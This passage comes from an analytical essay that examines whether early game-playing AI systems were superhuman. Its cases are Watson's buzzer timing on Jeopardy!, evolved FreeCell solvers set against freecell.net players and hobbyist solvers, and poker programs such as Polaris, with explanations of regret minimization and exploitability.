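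In simulations, Watson won 50% of games with simple rules for these decisions and 70% with the full set of strategies, so a good part of its success had little to do with understanding English. The blogger dreeves complained about this at the time and suggested that the show place Daily Doubles at random so that nobody could benefit from studying past boards. But dreeves's bigger objection, in *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!* (2011), was to the buzzer.

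### The dispute over the buzzer

Watson couldn't see or hear. Gondek (2010) explained in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the board. When a staff member turned on the light that opens the buzzers, Watson got an electronic signal. If it had a good enough answer ready, it triggered a mechanical thumb that pressed an ordinary Jeopardy! buzzer.

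Gondek argued that this arrangement was fair because the best human players don't wait for the light. They listen to the host and time their press for the instant the last word ends. Watson could only react to the signal, so a person with perfect timing could beat it. Watson also sometimes failed to work out its answer in time.

Timing the buzzer perfectly is hard, and pressing too early loses a player half a second. Jennings told TIME's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* that Watson could produce a "microsecond-precise buzz every single time", and that human reflexes couldn't compete. Computerwoche reported that he called the games "scrupulously fair" on his website, but wrote that Watson wasn't yet good enough to beat top players without its buzzer advantage.

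Other contestants have made similar points about games between people. In *Jeopardy Champion*, Keany recalled that in one of her games she knew about 40% more answers than she got to give, because an opponent was better with the buzzer.

dreeves accepted that each side had an advantage the other lacked, but thought it would be quite a coincidence if the two cancelled out. He proposed treating everyone who buzzed within the first fraction of a second as tied, and choosing among them at random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would have dropped the buzzers and had the contestants take turns. Aaronson (2011) expected that Watson would still have done amazingly well, but in a much closer match.

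IBM's team used its simulator to estimate how often Watson won the buzz when it and both opponents tried to answer. Watson won roughly 80% of the time against ordinary contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against the very best. Three equally fast players would each win a third of the time.

Suppose Watson tries to answer 70 of every 100 clues against two of the ten best players, who each try to answer 85.5%. If all three decide independently, both opponents will also buzz on about 51 of Watson's 70. Watson would win the buzz on 36 of these at its estimated rate, but on only 17 with average speed, a difference of 19 clues in every 100 before counting those on which only one opponent buzzes. This rough calculation suggests that Jennings was probably right about how much the buzzer mattered.

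Other departures from the normal game were smaller. The match had no picture or sound clues, which Watson couldn't have answered, though Gondek noted that the producers also leave these out for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. But Watson couldn't hear its opponents, and it once repeated a wrong answer that one of them had just given.

Fast reflexes are part of Jeopardy!, and Jennings had benefited from his own skill with the buzzer for 74 games. When the question is who wins under the show's rules, Watson's speed counts like any other ability. But the evidence doesn't show that Watson was superhuman at answering questions.

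### From the quiz show to medicine

IBM had wanted more than a quiz champion from the start. By 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues had begun adapting DeepQA to medicine, among other fields. During the broadcasts, IBM executives talked about transforming many industries, but the most concrete example they gave, according to IEEE Spectrum, was helping clinicians diagnose a difficult case. PBS (2011) reported that Watson would go to Columbia University Medical Center next.

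Winning at Jeopardy! was weak evidence that Watson would work in medicine, since buzzing quickly and betting well don't help a doctor. A later IBM company history, *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, gives examples of what the technology went on to do in finance, weather forecasting and satellite image analysis, but none in medicine. Medicine had been IBM's leading example in 2011, so its absence suggests that the medical work achieved much less than the company had hoped.

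## FreeCell solvers built with genetic algorithms, 2009 to 2013

A program and a person can be compared at FreeCell by giving both the same deals and counting how many each solves. This should be simpler than comparing them at Jeopardy!, because FreeCell has no buzzer, betting or opponent. The 2011 paper behind Bostrom's "superhuman" rating didn't compare them this way, and its solver won a smaller share of deals than several people did.

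The game starts with a full deck face up in eight columns, four of seven cards and four of six. Only the card at the open end of a column can move. It can go on the end of another column if the card there is one rank higher and of the opposite colour, so a black seven can go on a red eight. It can also go into an empty column, or into one of four "free cells" that hold one card each. The player wins by building up each suit from ace to king on its own foundation pile. Cards on the foundations stay there. Most computer versions let people move a run of cards at once, but only if there are enough empty cells and columns to move the cards one by one.

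Microsoft made FreeCell famous by including it in Windows 95 with 32,000 numbered deals. Jim Horne, who programmed this version, generated the deals at random. According to Keller's *FreeCell*, a collection of questions and answers about the game, more than 100 volunteers set out in August 1994 to solve them all. By April 1995 they had solved every deal except number 11982. At least eight programs, most of them designed to search exhaustively, have also failed to solve that deal. The set, known as Microsoft 32K, became the standard test for FreeCell solvers.

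Malte Helmert proved the NP-completeness result in Bostrom's table, which concerns how the work of solving FreeCell grows with the size of the deck. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly by playing it through, but with every known method, the time to find one can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of cards. Helmert attributed the difficulty largely to choices between two cards that could go in the same place, such as two red sixes that could each go on a black seven.

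A real deck always has 52 cards, so the number of possible deals is fixed at about 8 × 10^67, and the theorem sets no minimum on the time needed to solve any of them. The theorem also concerns the worst cases, whereas Keller estimates that almost anyone with reasonable experience can solve about half the deals on the first try.

### Why standard searches ran out of memory

Even so, a 52-card deal has too many possible move sequences for a program to try them all. Paul and Helmert (2016) found in *Optimal Solitaire Game Solutions Using A∗ Search and Deadlock Analysis* that the shortest solutions to the first 5,000 Microsoft deals average 77 moves. With only three choices at each move, there would be 3^77, or more than 5 × 10^36, sequences of that length.

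In *GA-FreeCell*, Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper (2011) started with a standard method called iterative deepening. The program follows a line of moves to a fixed depth, then backs up and tries another. If none leads to a solution, it starts again with a greater depth. This takes little memory because the program stores only the line it is following.

However, the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position, so the program repeats a lot of work. The usual remedy is a transposition table, which records the positions the program has already reached. But FreeCell has so many positions that the table filled all 2 GB of the computer's memory, and the program solved almost none of the deals.

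The researchers then tried iterative deepening A* (IDA*), which adds a heuristic function. It solved fewer than 1% of the deals they tested and ran out of memory on the rest. However, they used the heuristic only to decide which moves to try first. IDA* normally also uses it to abandon lines that can't reach a solution within the current limit, so this was a fairly weak test of the method.

### Staged deepening

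George Heineman, a co-author of the textbook *Algorithms in a Nutshell*, had published a better approach in 2009. His method, staged deepening, saves memory by throwing most positions away:

1. The program takes the most promising position from a sorted list. At first, the list contains only the starting deal.
2. From that position, it tries sequences of k moves, where k is a fixed number. It uses a transposition table to avoid going in circles, but doesn't calculate the heuristic function along the way.
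3. It scores the positions it finds exactly k moves away and adds them to the list. A new position replaces an old one with the same score, which keeps the list short.
4. If the table has reached 200,000 positions, the program empties it.
5. Unless one of the new positions is a solution, the program goes back to step 1.

A FreeCell solver can discard positions because several orders of moves usually work, so it rarely has to return to a much earlier position. Discarding them would be a serious problem in a puzzle that needed a lot of backtracking. Many FreeCell moves are also irreversible. For example, a card can't leave its foundation, and a card from an unsorted column can't go back where it was.

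The program may find a solution that is much longer than necessary. It may also discard the only positions that lead to a solution, so its failure doesn't prove that a deal is impossible.

Heineman's heuristic function finds the next card that each foundation needs, counts the cards on top of it, and adds the four counts. It doubles the total if there are no empty cells or columns. In a new deal, the next cards are the aces, and the total averages about 11. Keller found this to be a very weak measure of difficulty. Deal 1941, probably the hardest of the 31,999 solvable deals, has a total of only 14. Deal 164 has a total of 20, yet a player can win it without using the free cells.

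Heineman's solver still managed 96% of Microsoft 32K. To do better, Elyasaf and colleagues kept the search method and changed the heuristic function.

### How GA-FreeCell evolved its heuristic function

They began with nine simple measures of a position, including Heineman's count. Another measure counts the cards not yet on the foundations, one counts the cards in columns that are already completely in order, and one counts empty cells and columns. Three use the top cards of the foundations: how far the lowest is from a king, how high the highest is, and the gap between them. One checks whether the cards at the buried ends of the columns are high, since a king does little harm there and an ace does a lot. The last is the average rank of the cards at the open ends of the columns minus the average rank of the top foundation cards.

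Only Heineman's measure could guide the search on its own, so the researchers combined all nine in a weighted sum:

H = Σ w_i h_i = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₉h₉

Each h is one of the measures, divided by its largest possible value so that it lies between 0 and 1. Each w is a weight between 0 and 1. A low H means the position should be close to a solution.

Here is a simplified example with three measures. Suppose that positions A and B both have 40 cards left to place, so the foundations hold 12 cards and their average rank is 3. In A, the next cards needed have six cards on top of them, and the cards at the open ends of the columns have an average rank of 8. In B, the numbers are eight and 5. If the weights are 0.1 for cards left, 0.1 for Heineman's count and 0.8 for the difference between the averages, and the largest possible values are 52, 50 and 13, then

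H(A) = 0.1 × 40/52 + 0.1 × 6/50 + 0.8 × 5/13 ≈ 0.40

H(B) = 0.1 × 40/52 + 0.1 × 8/50 + 0.8 × 2/13 ≈ 0.22

The program would continue from B because B's columns end in lower cards, which can go to the foundations sooner. Heineman's count alone would have ranked A higher.

The genetic algorithm's job was to find good weights. It kept a population of 40 to 60 candidate solvers, each of which was just a list of nine weights. To make a new generation, it picked candidates at random, with better ones more likely to be picked in proportion to their fitness. It then did one of three things:

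- Reproduction (20% of the time) copied a candidate unchanged.
- Crossover (70%) cut two lists at the same point and swapped the ends. With three weights, crossing (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) after the first number gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1).
- Mutation (10%) gave each weight in a list a one in ten chance of changing to a new random value.

The best candidate always survived.

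Fitness measured how much less searching a candidate needed than Heineman's heuristic function. For each deal, the algorithm ran staged deepening with the candidate's weights and counted the positions it examined. A candidate that needed 70% fewer positions scored 0.7 on that deal. A candidate that solved the deal without needing fewer positions scored almost zero, and one that failed to solve it within two minutes scored zero.

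At first, each candidate played ten random deals from a training set of 1,000. The scores fluctuated widely because some candidates happened to get easy deals, and the population hardly improved. The researchers couldn't simply use more deals, since the first few generations already took more than eight hours.

They solved this by evolving the deals too, an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis. Each member of a second population was a set of six deals, and its fitness was higher if the solvers had to search more to solve them. Easy sets therefore died out as the solvers improved. Each solver faced two sets, or 12 deals, and the deals evolved once for every five generations of solvers. Putting six deals in a set was important because, when the researchers used single deals, the solvers became good at the current deals and bad at others.

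One of the best evolved solvers gave 0.77 of its weight to the difference between the average ranks and none to empty cells and columns. Empty spaces may have received no weight because their number rises as a position improves, while H is supposed to fall, and the algorithm couldn't use negative weights. Other good solvers relied less on the difference between the averages.

### Results against Heineman's heuristic function

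The best evolved solver, GA-FreeCell, solved 31,475 of the 32,000 deals, compared with 30,859 for Heineman's heuristic function. This cut failures from 1,141 to 525. On the deals each version solved, GA-FreeCell examined 87% fewer positions on average, took 93% less time, and found solutions that were 41% shorter.

These averages leave out unsolved deals, so they cover slightly different sets of deals. That probably makes GA-FreeCell look worse, because its averages include hundreds of hard deals that the older version never solved. The training deals don't explain the improvement either, since they were only 1,000 of the 32,000 and the results on the rest were very similar.

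The paper also gives averages that count each failure as a billion positions. It reports an average of about 76 million for Heineman's heuristic function, but 1,141 failures in 32,000 deals should give only about 37 million, so the published number appears to be wrong. The 87% reduction doesn't depend on this average.

### The comparison with people on freecell.net

GA-FreeCell clearly improved on Heineman's solver, but the evidence that it beat people is much weaker, since nobody played against it. Elyasaf and colleagues downloaded the public statistics of freecell.net, a website where people play FreeCell, on April 12, 2011, and looked at the 76 people who had played more than 30,000 games.

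The most frequent player had won 97.61% of 147,219 games. GA-FreeCell had solved 98.36% of Microsoft 32K, so the researchers ranked it first. But the number of games someone has played is a poor measure of skill. The third most frequent player had won only 66.40%. When the researchers sorted the list by win rate instead, GA-FreeCell came ninth.

The solver therefore did better than 68 of these 76 people and worse than the other eight. The researchers also entered it in the 2011 Humies, which are awards for evolutionary programs that produce results competitive with people's. Their entry, also titled *GA-FreeCell*, nevertheless claimed that the solver had beaten "all human players of FreeCell on record".

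The two sides also played different deals. Elyasaf and colleagues knew that freecell.net generated its deals differently but assumed this favoured neither side because the deals were random. According to Keller, the site starts people on easier deals, with more of the low cards near the open ends of the columns. The deals get harder after every ten wins in a row and become fully random only after 50. If a loss sends a player back to the start, someone who wins 97.61% of the time would play fully random deals in only about 30% of games (0.9761^50 ≈ 0.30). This would inflate people's win rates.

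Other differences put people at a disadvantage. The site doesn't let them undo a move, so one careless click can lose a game, while a solver can examine hundreds of thousands of positions before making a move. A person's record also includes games from when they were learning, and some people play for speed.

A fairer comparison would use the same deals and let people try again, and there is some evidence of this kind. Almost two dozen people told Keller that they had played all 32,000 Microsoft deals, and most said they had won every one except 11982. Nobody checked these reports, and the players could retry a deal as often as they liked. But a solver also searches by trying moves and backing up, and GA-FreeCell still failed to solve 524 solvable deals.

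GA-FreeCell was much faster than people, taking about three seconds per deal against 241 seconds for the most frequent player. Some of this difference comes from moving the cards, because the three seconds cover only the time a processor needs to find a solution. One program's solutions to Microsoft 32K average about 46 moves, even when a run of cards counts as one move. At one move per second, a person would spend about 46 seconds moving cards. Subtracting that from 241 seconds leaves more than three minutes, so moving the cards explains only a small part of the difference.

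By the strict definition of "superhuman", then, GA-FreeCell earned the word for speed but not for the share of deals it could solve.

### The 2012 solver

In slides for the 2013 Humies, Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper (2013) wrote of GA-FreeCell that "some humans can still beat us" and that the gap between it and the best players had turned out to be significant. More tuning of the genetic algorithm didn't close the gap.

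GA-FreeCell uses the same nine weights throughout a game, although what matters in a position may change as play goes on. *Evolutionary Design of FreeCell Solvers*, published by Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper in December 2012, described Policy-FreeCell, a solver that could switch between sets of weights.

It has five rules in a fixed order, each with a condition and its own set of weights. The program uses the weights of the first rule whose condition is true, or a default set if no condition is true. A condition might check whether a certain number of cards remain, or roughly how far the game has progressed. To estimate progress, the program calculates g/(g + h), where g is the number of moves so far and h is one of the nine measures. If it has made 10 moves and h is 5, the result is 10/15, so it treats the game as two-thirds complete.

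The researchers used genetic programming, which evolves formulas or pieces of code as well as numbers, to produce the rules' conditions. Crossover could swap whole rules between solvers, or just their conditions or weights. The researchers also tried ordinary genetic programming without the rule structure, but it did worse than Heineman's heuristic function.

The results on Microsoft 32K were as follows. All the averages leave out unsolved deals.

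| Heuristic function | Deals solved | Positions examined | Seconds | Moves in solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heineman's | 30,859 | 1,780,216 | 44.45 | 255 |
| Genetic algorithm, gradually harder deals | 17,748 | 182,132 | 1.77 | 151 |
| GA-FreeCell | 31,475 | 230,345 | 2.95 | 151 |
| Policy-FreeCell | 31,888 | 385,568 | 2.61 | 177 |

The solver in the second row trained on a fixed sequence of increasingly hard deals instead of an evolving population. It failed on nearly half the deals, and the averages leave those out, which is why it looks the most efficient. It used the same kind of weighted sum as GA-FreeCell, so the difference between 17,748 and 31,475 shows how much the choice of training deals mattered.

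Policy-FreeCell solved 99.65% of the deals. It examined more positions than GA-FreeCell and found longer solutions, so the rules mainly helped it solve deals that GA-FreeCell had not.

Elyasaf and colleagues compared Policy-FreeCell with new statistics from freecell.net, downloaded on December 13, 2011. This time 83 people had played more than 30,000 games. The best had won 99.33% of 39,102 games, so Policy-FreeCell came first by win rate as well as by speed. GA-FreeCell fell to 11th. The 2013 slides include the conclusion that the new solver was better than all humans.

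But the minimum of 30,000 games may have excluded the best players. Keller reports that by December 2013 one person on the site had won 20,000 games in a row without being able to undo a move, and another had won 19,793. An account with 20,000 games wouldn't have qualified for the comparison. Nearly all of the 20,000 deals would have been fully random, since the easier deals stop after 50 wins.

Policy-FreeCell failed on about one deal in 286. If its failures were random, its chance of winning 20,000 deals in a row would be 0.9965^20,000, or less than one in 10^30. The best human players were therefore still much more reliable than the improved solver.

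### Hobbyists' solvers and the best possible play

Computers could already do far better than either evolved solver. In 1994, the programmer Don Woods ran a solver on a million random deals, and it solved all but 14. Theodore Pringle and Shlomi Fish ran more than 8.5 billion deals and found that about one in 84,000 is impossible, as Masten (2022) reports in *FreeCell*. A million random deals should therefore include about 12 impossible ones, so Woods's solver probably solved all or nearly all of the deals that could be won.

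Adrian Ettlinger later extended Woods's program and used it to check Microsoft 32K, where it solved every deal except 11982. By 2009, Fish's open-source Freecell Solver could work through the whole set in a little over three minutes on a desktop computer, or about six milliseconds per deal, compared with three seconds for GA-FreeCell.

Elyasaf and colleagues knew of many solvers on the web but considered Heineman's the best. Their paper called GA-FreeCell the best *published* solver, which may have been true of the academic literature. The 2011 award entry claimed that GA-FreeCell also needed less search and time than any unpublished method on the hardest known deals. The claim about time is very hard to believe, given Freecell Solver's speed.

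The hobbyists' programs therefore support Bostrom's verdict on FreeCell better than the paper he cited does. A solver that wins every winnable deal can't lose to a person on win rate, but the best people come close to matching it. One deal in 84,000 is impossible, so even a perfect player would have about a one in five chance of meeting at least one such deal in 20,000 games. The record streak is already about as good as anyone could expect, which leaves computers very little room to beat the best people on win rate.

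Computers have more room to outperform people in harder versions of the game. Fish and others have established that, with two free cells instead of four, 25,381 of the Microsoft deals can be solved and the other 6,619 can't. Proving that a deal is impossible means ruling out every line of play, which a person can rarely do.

Programs can also look for the shortest solution. General-purpose planning programs, which work from a description of a puzzle's rules, had done badly on FreeCell with a full deck. Elyasaf and colleagues considered the game too hard for A*, the standard method for finding shortest solutions, but Paul and Helmert showed in 2016 that A* could solve it with a better heuristic function.

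Their function starts with the number of cards not yet on a foundation, because each needs at least one more move. Some cards need two, as when the three of hearts is under the nine of hearts. The nine has to move out of the way before the three can go to the foundation, and the nine must move again later. In longer loops, each card is blocked by another in the loop, and at least one of them has to move twice. The function finds the smallest set of cards that includes at least one from every loop it considers, and adds the size of this set to the starting number.

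A* always continues from the position with the lowest total of moves made and estimated moves left. Because the estimate is never too high, the first solution A* completes is a shortest one. For Microsoft's deal 1, the estimate at the start was 73 moves, and the shortest solution took 82.

Paul and Helmert's program found the shortest possible solutions to all of the first 5,000 Microsoft deals. It took 39.9 seconds per deal on average, although the slowest took nearly two hours. GA-FreeCell's solutions to the full set had about twice as many moves on average.

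People sometimes find solutions close to the shortest possible. For deal 1941, K. H. Rodgers found a 36-move solution by hand in 1997 or earlier, counting a run of cards as one move. The shortest solution found by Danny A. Jones's powerful solver takes 35 moves.

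## Poker programs up to 2013

Poker players, unlike FreeCell players, can't see every card from the start. This makes poker harder to program and the results harder to interpret, since a lucky run of cards can hide a large difference in skill. Bostrom's rating for poker programs, "varied", covers several forms of Texas hold 'em in which programs had made very different amounts of progress.

Researchers worked mostly on heads-up limit, and in 2008 a program beat a team of professionals at it. Heads-up no-limit programs were weaker. According to the poker magazine Card Player, Michael Bowling, who led the University of Alberta's poker research group, put the group's program at "a low-level professional level". In three-player limit, programs mainly played one another. There was hardly any evidence of how programs performed in full-ring games.

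### Why looking ahead isn't enough

A chess program looks ahead at possible moves and replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that leads to the best one. It can do this because the value of a chess position doesn't depend on what the players would have done in some other position.

In poker, the value of betting with a weak hand depends on how often the player bets with strong ones, so a program can't work it out from the weak hand alone. Suppose there is $300 in the pot on the last round of betting, and a player bets another $100. The opponent has a middling hand that beats a bluff but nothing else. Calling (matching the bet) risks $100 to win $400, so it breaks even if one bet in five is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent should fold, and then bluffing becomes more profitable. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent should call,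 and then bluffing loses money.

The program also has to act without knowing what situation it is in. At the start of a heads-up hand, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards. The program has to make the same choice against all of them, so finding the best move against each pair separately doesn't help. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. A complete strategy gives the probabilities of folding, calling and raising at every information set.

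### What a Nash equilibrium guarantees

Most of the leading programs aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely.

In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other's losses, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the players take turns in each seat. This holds even if the opponent knows the whole strategy. But it may win less from weak players than it could. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock will break even on average against the equilibrium strategy, although an opponent who noticed the pattern could beat them every time by playing paper.

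With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose money on average. Suppose three people each pick heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. All three picking at random is an equilibrium, and so is all three picking heads, because anyone who switched to tails would pay $2. But if one person picks at random while the other two always pick heads, the random player picks tails half the time and loses $1 per round on average, despite following an equilibrium strategy. This can happen without the other two making a deal. So even a program that had calculated an equilibrium for full-ring poker could lose money.

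### Learning from regret

In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a way of approximating equilibria called counterfactual regret minimization. It uses self-play. After each round, the program calculates its regret for every move, which is what that move would have earned minus what its current strategy earned. It adds these up over all the rounds so far and chooses its next strategy by a formula called regret matching:

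probability of move a = R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺ over all moves)

Here R⁺(a) is the total regret for move a, or zero if the total is negative. If no move has positive regret, the program gives every move the same probability.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose two copies of the program start by always playing rock. They will always have the same strategy, so their expected score is always 0. In round 1, paper would have won a point and scissors would have lost one. Only paper has positive regret, so both copies switch to it.

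| Round | Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Total regret after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0%, 100%, 0% | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0%, 100%, 0% | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0%, 50%, 50% | −2, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 5 | 0%, 25%, 75% | −1.5, −0.25, 1.75 |
| 6 | 0%, 0%, 100% | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 |
| 7 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.5, −2.25, 1.75 |

In round 4, the opponent plays half paper and half scissors. Against that mixture, rock earns 0 on average, paper −0.5 and scissors 0.5. Adding these to the previous totals gives −2, 0.5 and 1.5, so in round 5 the program plays scissors 1.5/2, or 75%, of the time.

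By round 8, rock is back, at 22%. The strategy is going in a circle, but its average over all rounds gradually approaches the equilibrium. After seven rounds the average is 14% rock, 39% paper and 46% scissors, which is still far from a third each. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if each player's average regret is below ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium. After T rounds, the average regret in a game like this is at most

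Δ√A / √T

where Δ is the difference between the best and worst results and A is the number of moves. Here Δ is 2 and A is 3, so after a million rounds the average regret is at most about 0.0035. No opponent could then win more than about 0.007 points per round from the average strategy.

In poker, the program keeps separate regrets for each information set. To value a call, it calculates what calling would earn on average if both copies followed their current strategies for the rest of the hand. It averages over the cards the opponent might hold, giving more weight to those with which the opponent would have bet the same way.

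The program then multiplies the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this information set, ignoring the player's own choices. This weighting is called "counterfactual" because it assumes the player was trying to get there. Suppose the current strategy calls half the time and folds half the time, and that calling wins 0.2 big blinds on average while folding loses 1. The strategy loses 0.4 on average, so the regret for calling is 0.6. If the cards and the opponent would lead there one time in 100, the program adds 0.006 to the total for calling. If the calculation included the player's own choices and the strategy always folded earlier, later situations would have no weight and the program would never learn to play them.

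Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. The program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set separately and still approach an equilibrium. To save time, it deals one random set of cards in each iteration instead of considering every deal. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, later sampling methods produced the basic strategies of Libratus and Pluribus, two much stronger programs.

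### Making the game smaller

Heads-up limit has about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, far too many for computers in 2007 to store a regret value for every move at each one. Researchers therefore used abstraction, which groups similar hands and makes the program play every hand in a group the same way.

Zinkevich and colleagues grouped hands by the average square of their final chance of winning. They used the square because it favours hands whose prospects will become clear. Suppose one hand will have a 50% chance of winning whatever cards come, while another is equally likely to end up a certain winner or a certain loser. Both win half the time, but the average square is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second is worth more because the player will know by the end whether to bet or fold.

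The program's developers split the starting hands into ten equal groups, then split each group into ten more every time the dealer turned up shared cards. This left about 57 million information sets, less than one five-millionth of the number in the full game. The program played two billion rounds against itself in less than two weeks on four processors. The resulting strategy was very close to an equilibrium of the smaller game. In the full game, it beat a version with five groups per round by 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g).

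But an opponent in a real game doesn't have to use the same groups. If the program treats two rather different hands as identical, it will play at least one of them badly, and its near-perfect score in the smaller game won't reveal the mistake.

### Why a match needs so many hands

According to Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, professionals have a rule of thumb that a strong player should aim for at least 50 mbb/g. With the standard deviation of 5,000 mbb assumed earlier, an edge of that size takes 40,000 hands to detect. An edge of 10 mbb/g is a fifth as large, so it takes 25 (5²) times as many hands, or a million. Zinkevich and colleagues also estimated that detecting an edge of 10 mbb/g takes more than a million hands. At 500 hands per session, a million hands would take 2,000 sessions.

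Duplicate matches reduce the effect of luck. Two programs play a series of hands, and the organizers erase both programs' memories and replay the series with the cards swapped, so that each side gets the same good and bad hands. Nobody can erase a person's memory, so matches against people use a team of two. While one person plays the program in one room, a teammate plays it in another with the cards swapped, and the organizers add up the two people's results.

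### Polaris against professionals

The University of Alberta group used this format for Polaris, its collection of heads-up limit programs. In July 2007 in Vancouver, Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in four duplicate matches of 500 hands per person, with $50,000 at stake (University of Alberta, *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*). Wise wrote in *Representing mankind*, an article for ESPN, that the poker world had questioned the choice of opponents, partly because hardly anyone in poker had heard of Eslami.

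The first match was a draw, Polaris won the second, and Laak and Eslami won the last two. Laak finished $2,670 ahead and Eslami $2,275 behind, for a combined profit of $395. With a $10 big blind, that was 39.5 big blinds over 3,990 hands, or about 10 mbb/g. The University of Alberta found no statistically significant difference between the teams, and its later analysis suggested that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions overall.

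In 2008 an improved Polaris played seven people associated with Stoxpoker, a poker coaching website. Three of them, Nick Grudzien, IJay Palansky and Matt Hawrilenko, had each won more than $1 million in their careers, according to *Man versus machine poker re-match* (2008). Two matches took place remotely and four at the Rio casino in Las Vegas. Each person again played 500 hands per match, and a combined difference of 25 big blinds or less counted as a draw. University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* gives these results, converted here to big blinds:

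| Match | Individual results | Combined | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote 1 | Hawrilenko +199.5, Palansky −174 | +25.5 | People |
| Remote 2 | Grudzien −2, Hendon −118 | −120 | Polaris |
| Live 1 | Grudzien −42, Hendon +37 | −5 | Draw |
| Live 2 | McRoberts +89.5, Acosta −39.5 | +50 | People |
| Live 3 | Newhouse +251.5, Palansky −307.5 | −56 | Polaris |
| Live 4 | Hawrilenko −60.5, Palansky −29 | −89.5 | Polaris |

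The third live match shows why the format matters. Mark Newhouse won a large amount, mostly because he had good cards, but Polaris won even more with the same cards against Palansky.

These results also give a rough idea of how much luck the format removed. The 12 individual results have a standard deviation of about 153 big blinds. If teammates' results were unrelated, their combined scores would have a standard deviation of about 216, but the actual figure is about 67. Reducing the noise to a third has the same effect as playing about ten times as many hands.

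Even so, too much luck remained to settle who was better. Polaris won 195 big blinds over about 6,000 hands, or 32.5 mbb/g. The standard error, estimated from the six combined scores, is about 27 mbb/g, so the win is only slightly more than one standard error above zero. Two equally good sides could easily have produced it.

In *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*, Harris (2008) reported that, according to Bowling, the new version could identify an opponent's style and switch strategies to counter it. Polaris had five strategies, named after colours, and the researchers had trained most of them on slightly altered versions of poker. "Orange", for example, was more aggressive because it came from a game in which the winner of each hand received 7% extra. Harris also wrote that Polaris used counterfactual regret to learn from hands it lost to the human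 players, but the researchers had used that method to calculate the strategies before the match.

### What the best possible opponent could win

The other main test was the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where programs could play far more hands than people could. Littman and Zinkevich reported in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that it began in 2006 with five teams playing only heads-up limit. The second competition included no-limit and attracted 28 teams from 10 countries, according to its organizer, AAAI. By 2012 there was also a three-player limit event, and Alberta's program Hyperborean won three gold medals, IEEE Spectrum reported in *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*.

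The organizers chose winners in two ways. In an instant runoff, they repeatedly removed the program that did worst against those still in the contest, which favoured programs that were hard to beat. In a bankroll event, they ranked programs by their total winnings against the whole field, which favoured those that won the most from weak opponents.

Neither method measured exploitability, which is how much a program would lose to the opponent best designed to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time loses most to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points per round.

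In hold 'em, finding a program's best opponent means working backwards from the end of every possible hand. Heads-up limit has about 9 × 10^17 states, and a computer that examined three billion per second would need ten years to visit them all. Johanson and colleagues sped this up by using the fact that a program can't see its opponent's cards, so its past bets give the same information about its own hand whatever the opponent holds. They could therefore calculate the probabilities of the program's possible hands once and use them for all the opponent's possible hands. They also treated equivalent suits as the same and divided the work among 72 processors, which finished in just over a day.

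The programs were surprisingly exploitable. Hyperborean, the least exploitable program tested from the 2010 competition, could lose 135 mbb/g. Six other entries could lose between 141 and 422. Polaris's five strategies from 2008 could each lose between 227 and 264. For comparison, folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and a good professional hopes to win 50.

Competition results had barely revealed this. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 heads-up limit competition, beat Hyperborean by about 3 mbb/g, but its exploitability was 300 mbb/g, more than twice Hyperborean's. PULPO, which won the bankroll event, had an exploitability of 399 mbb/g.

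Abstraction was a major cause. Polaris's "Pink" strategy approximated an equilibrium of a smaller game, yet it could lose 235 mbb/g in full hold 'em. As the learning method ran longer, the strategy kept improving in the smaller game, but its exploitability in the full game sometimes slowly rose. Larger abstractions helped, and the exploitability of Alberta's competition programs fell steadily from 2007 to 2010.

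### Which variants were superhuman

By these numbers, none of the tested programs was unbeatable, but that doesn't mean people could beat them. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could win the full 135 mbb/g without knowing Hyperborean's complete strategy in advance, and someone playing 500 hands sees only a tiny part of it. Polaris also switched between strategies, so an opponent prepared for one might do badly against another. Nobody knows how exploitable human professionals are, and they could well be more exploitable than these programs.

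Bostrom didn't name the variants at which he called programs superhuman, but heads-up limit is the most likely candidate. The 2008 match shows that Polaris could compete with very good professionals, but not that it was better than them. Programs were much less exploitable by 2010, so they may well have passed the best people before Bostrom's book came out. The clearest evidence came afterwards, when Alberta's Cepheus played so close to perfectly that Bowling, Burch and colleagues considered the game essentially solved (*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017).

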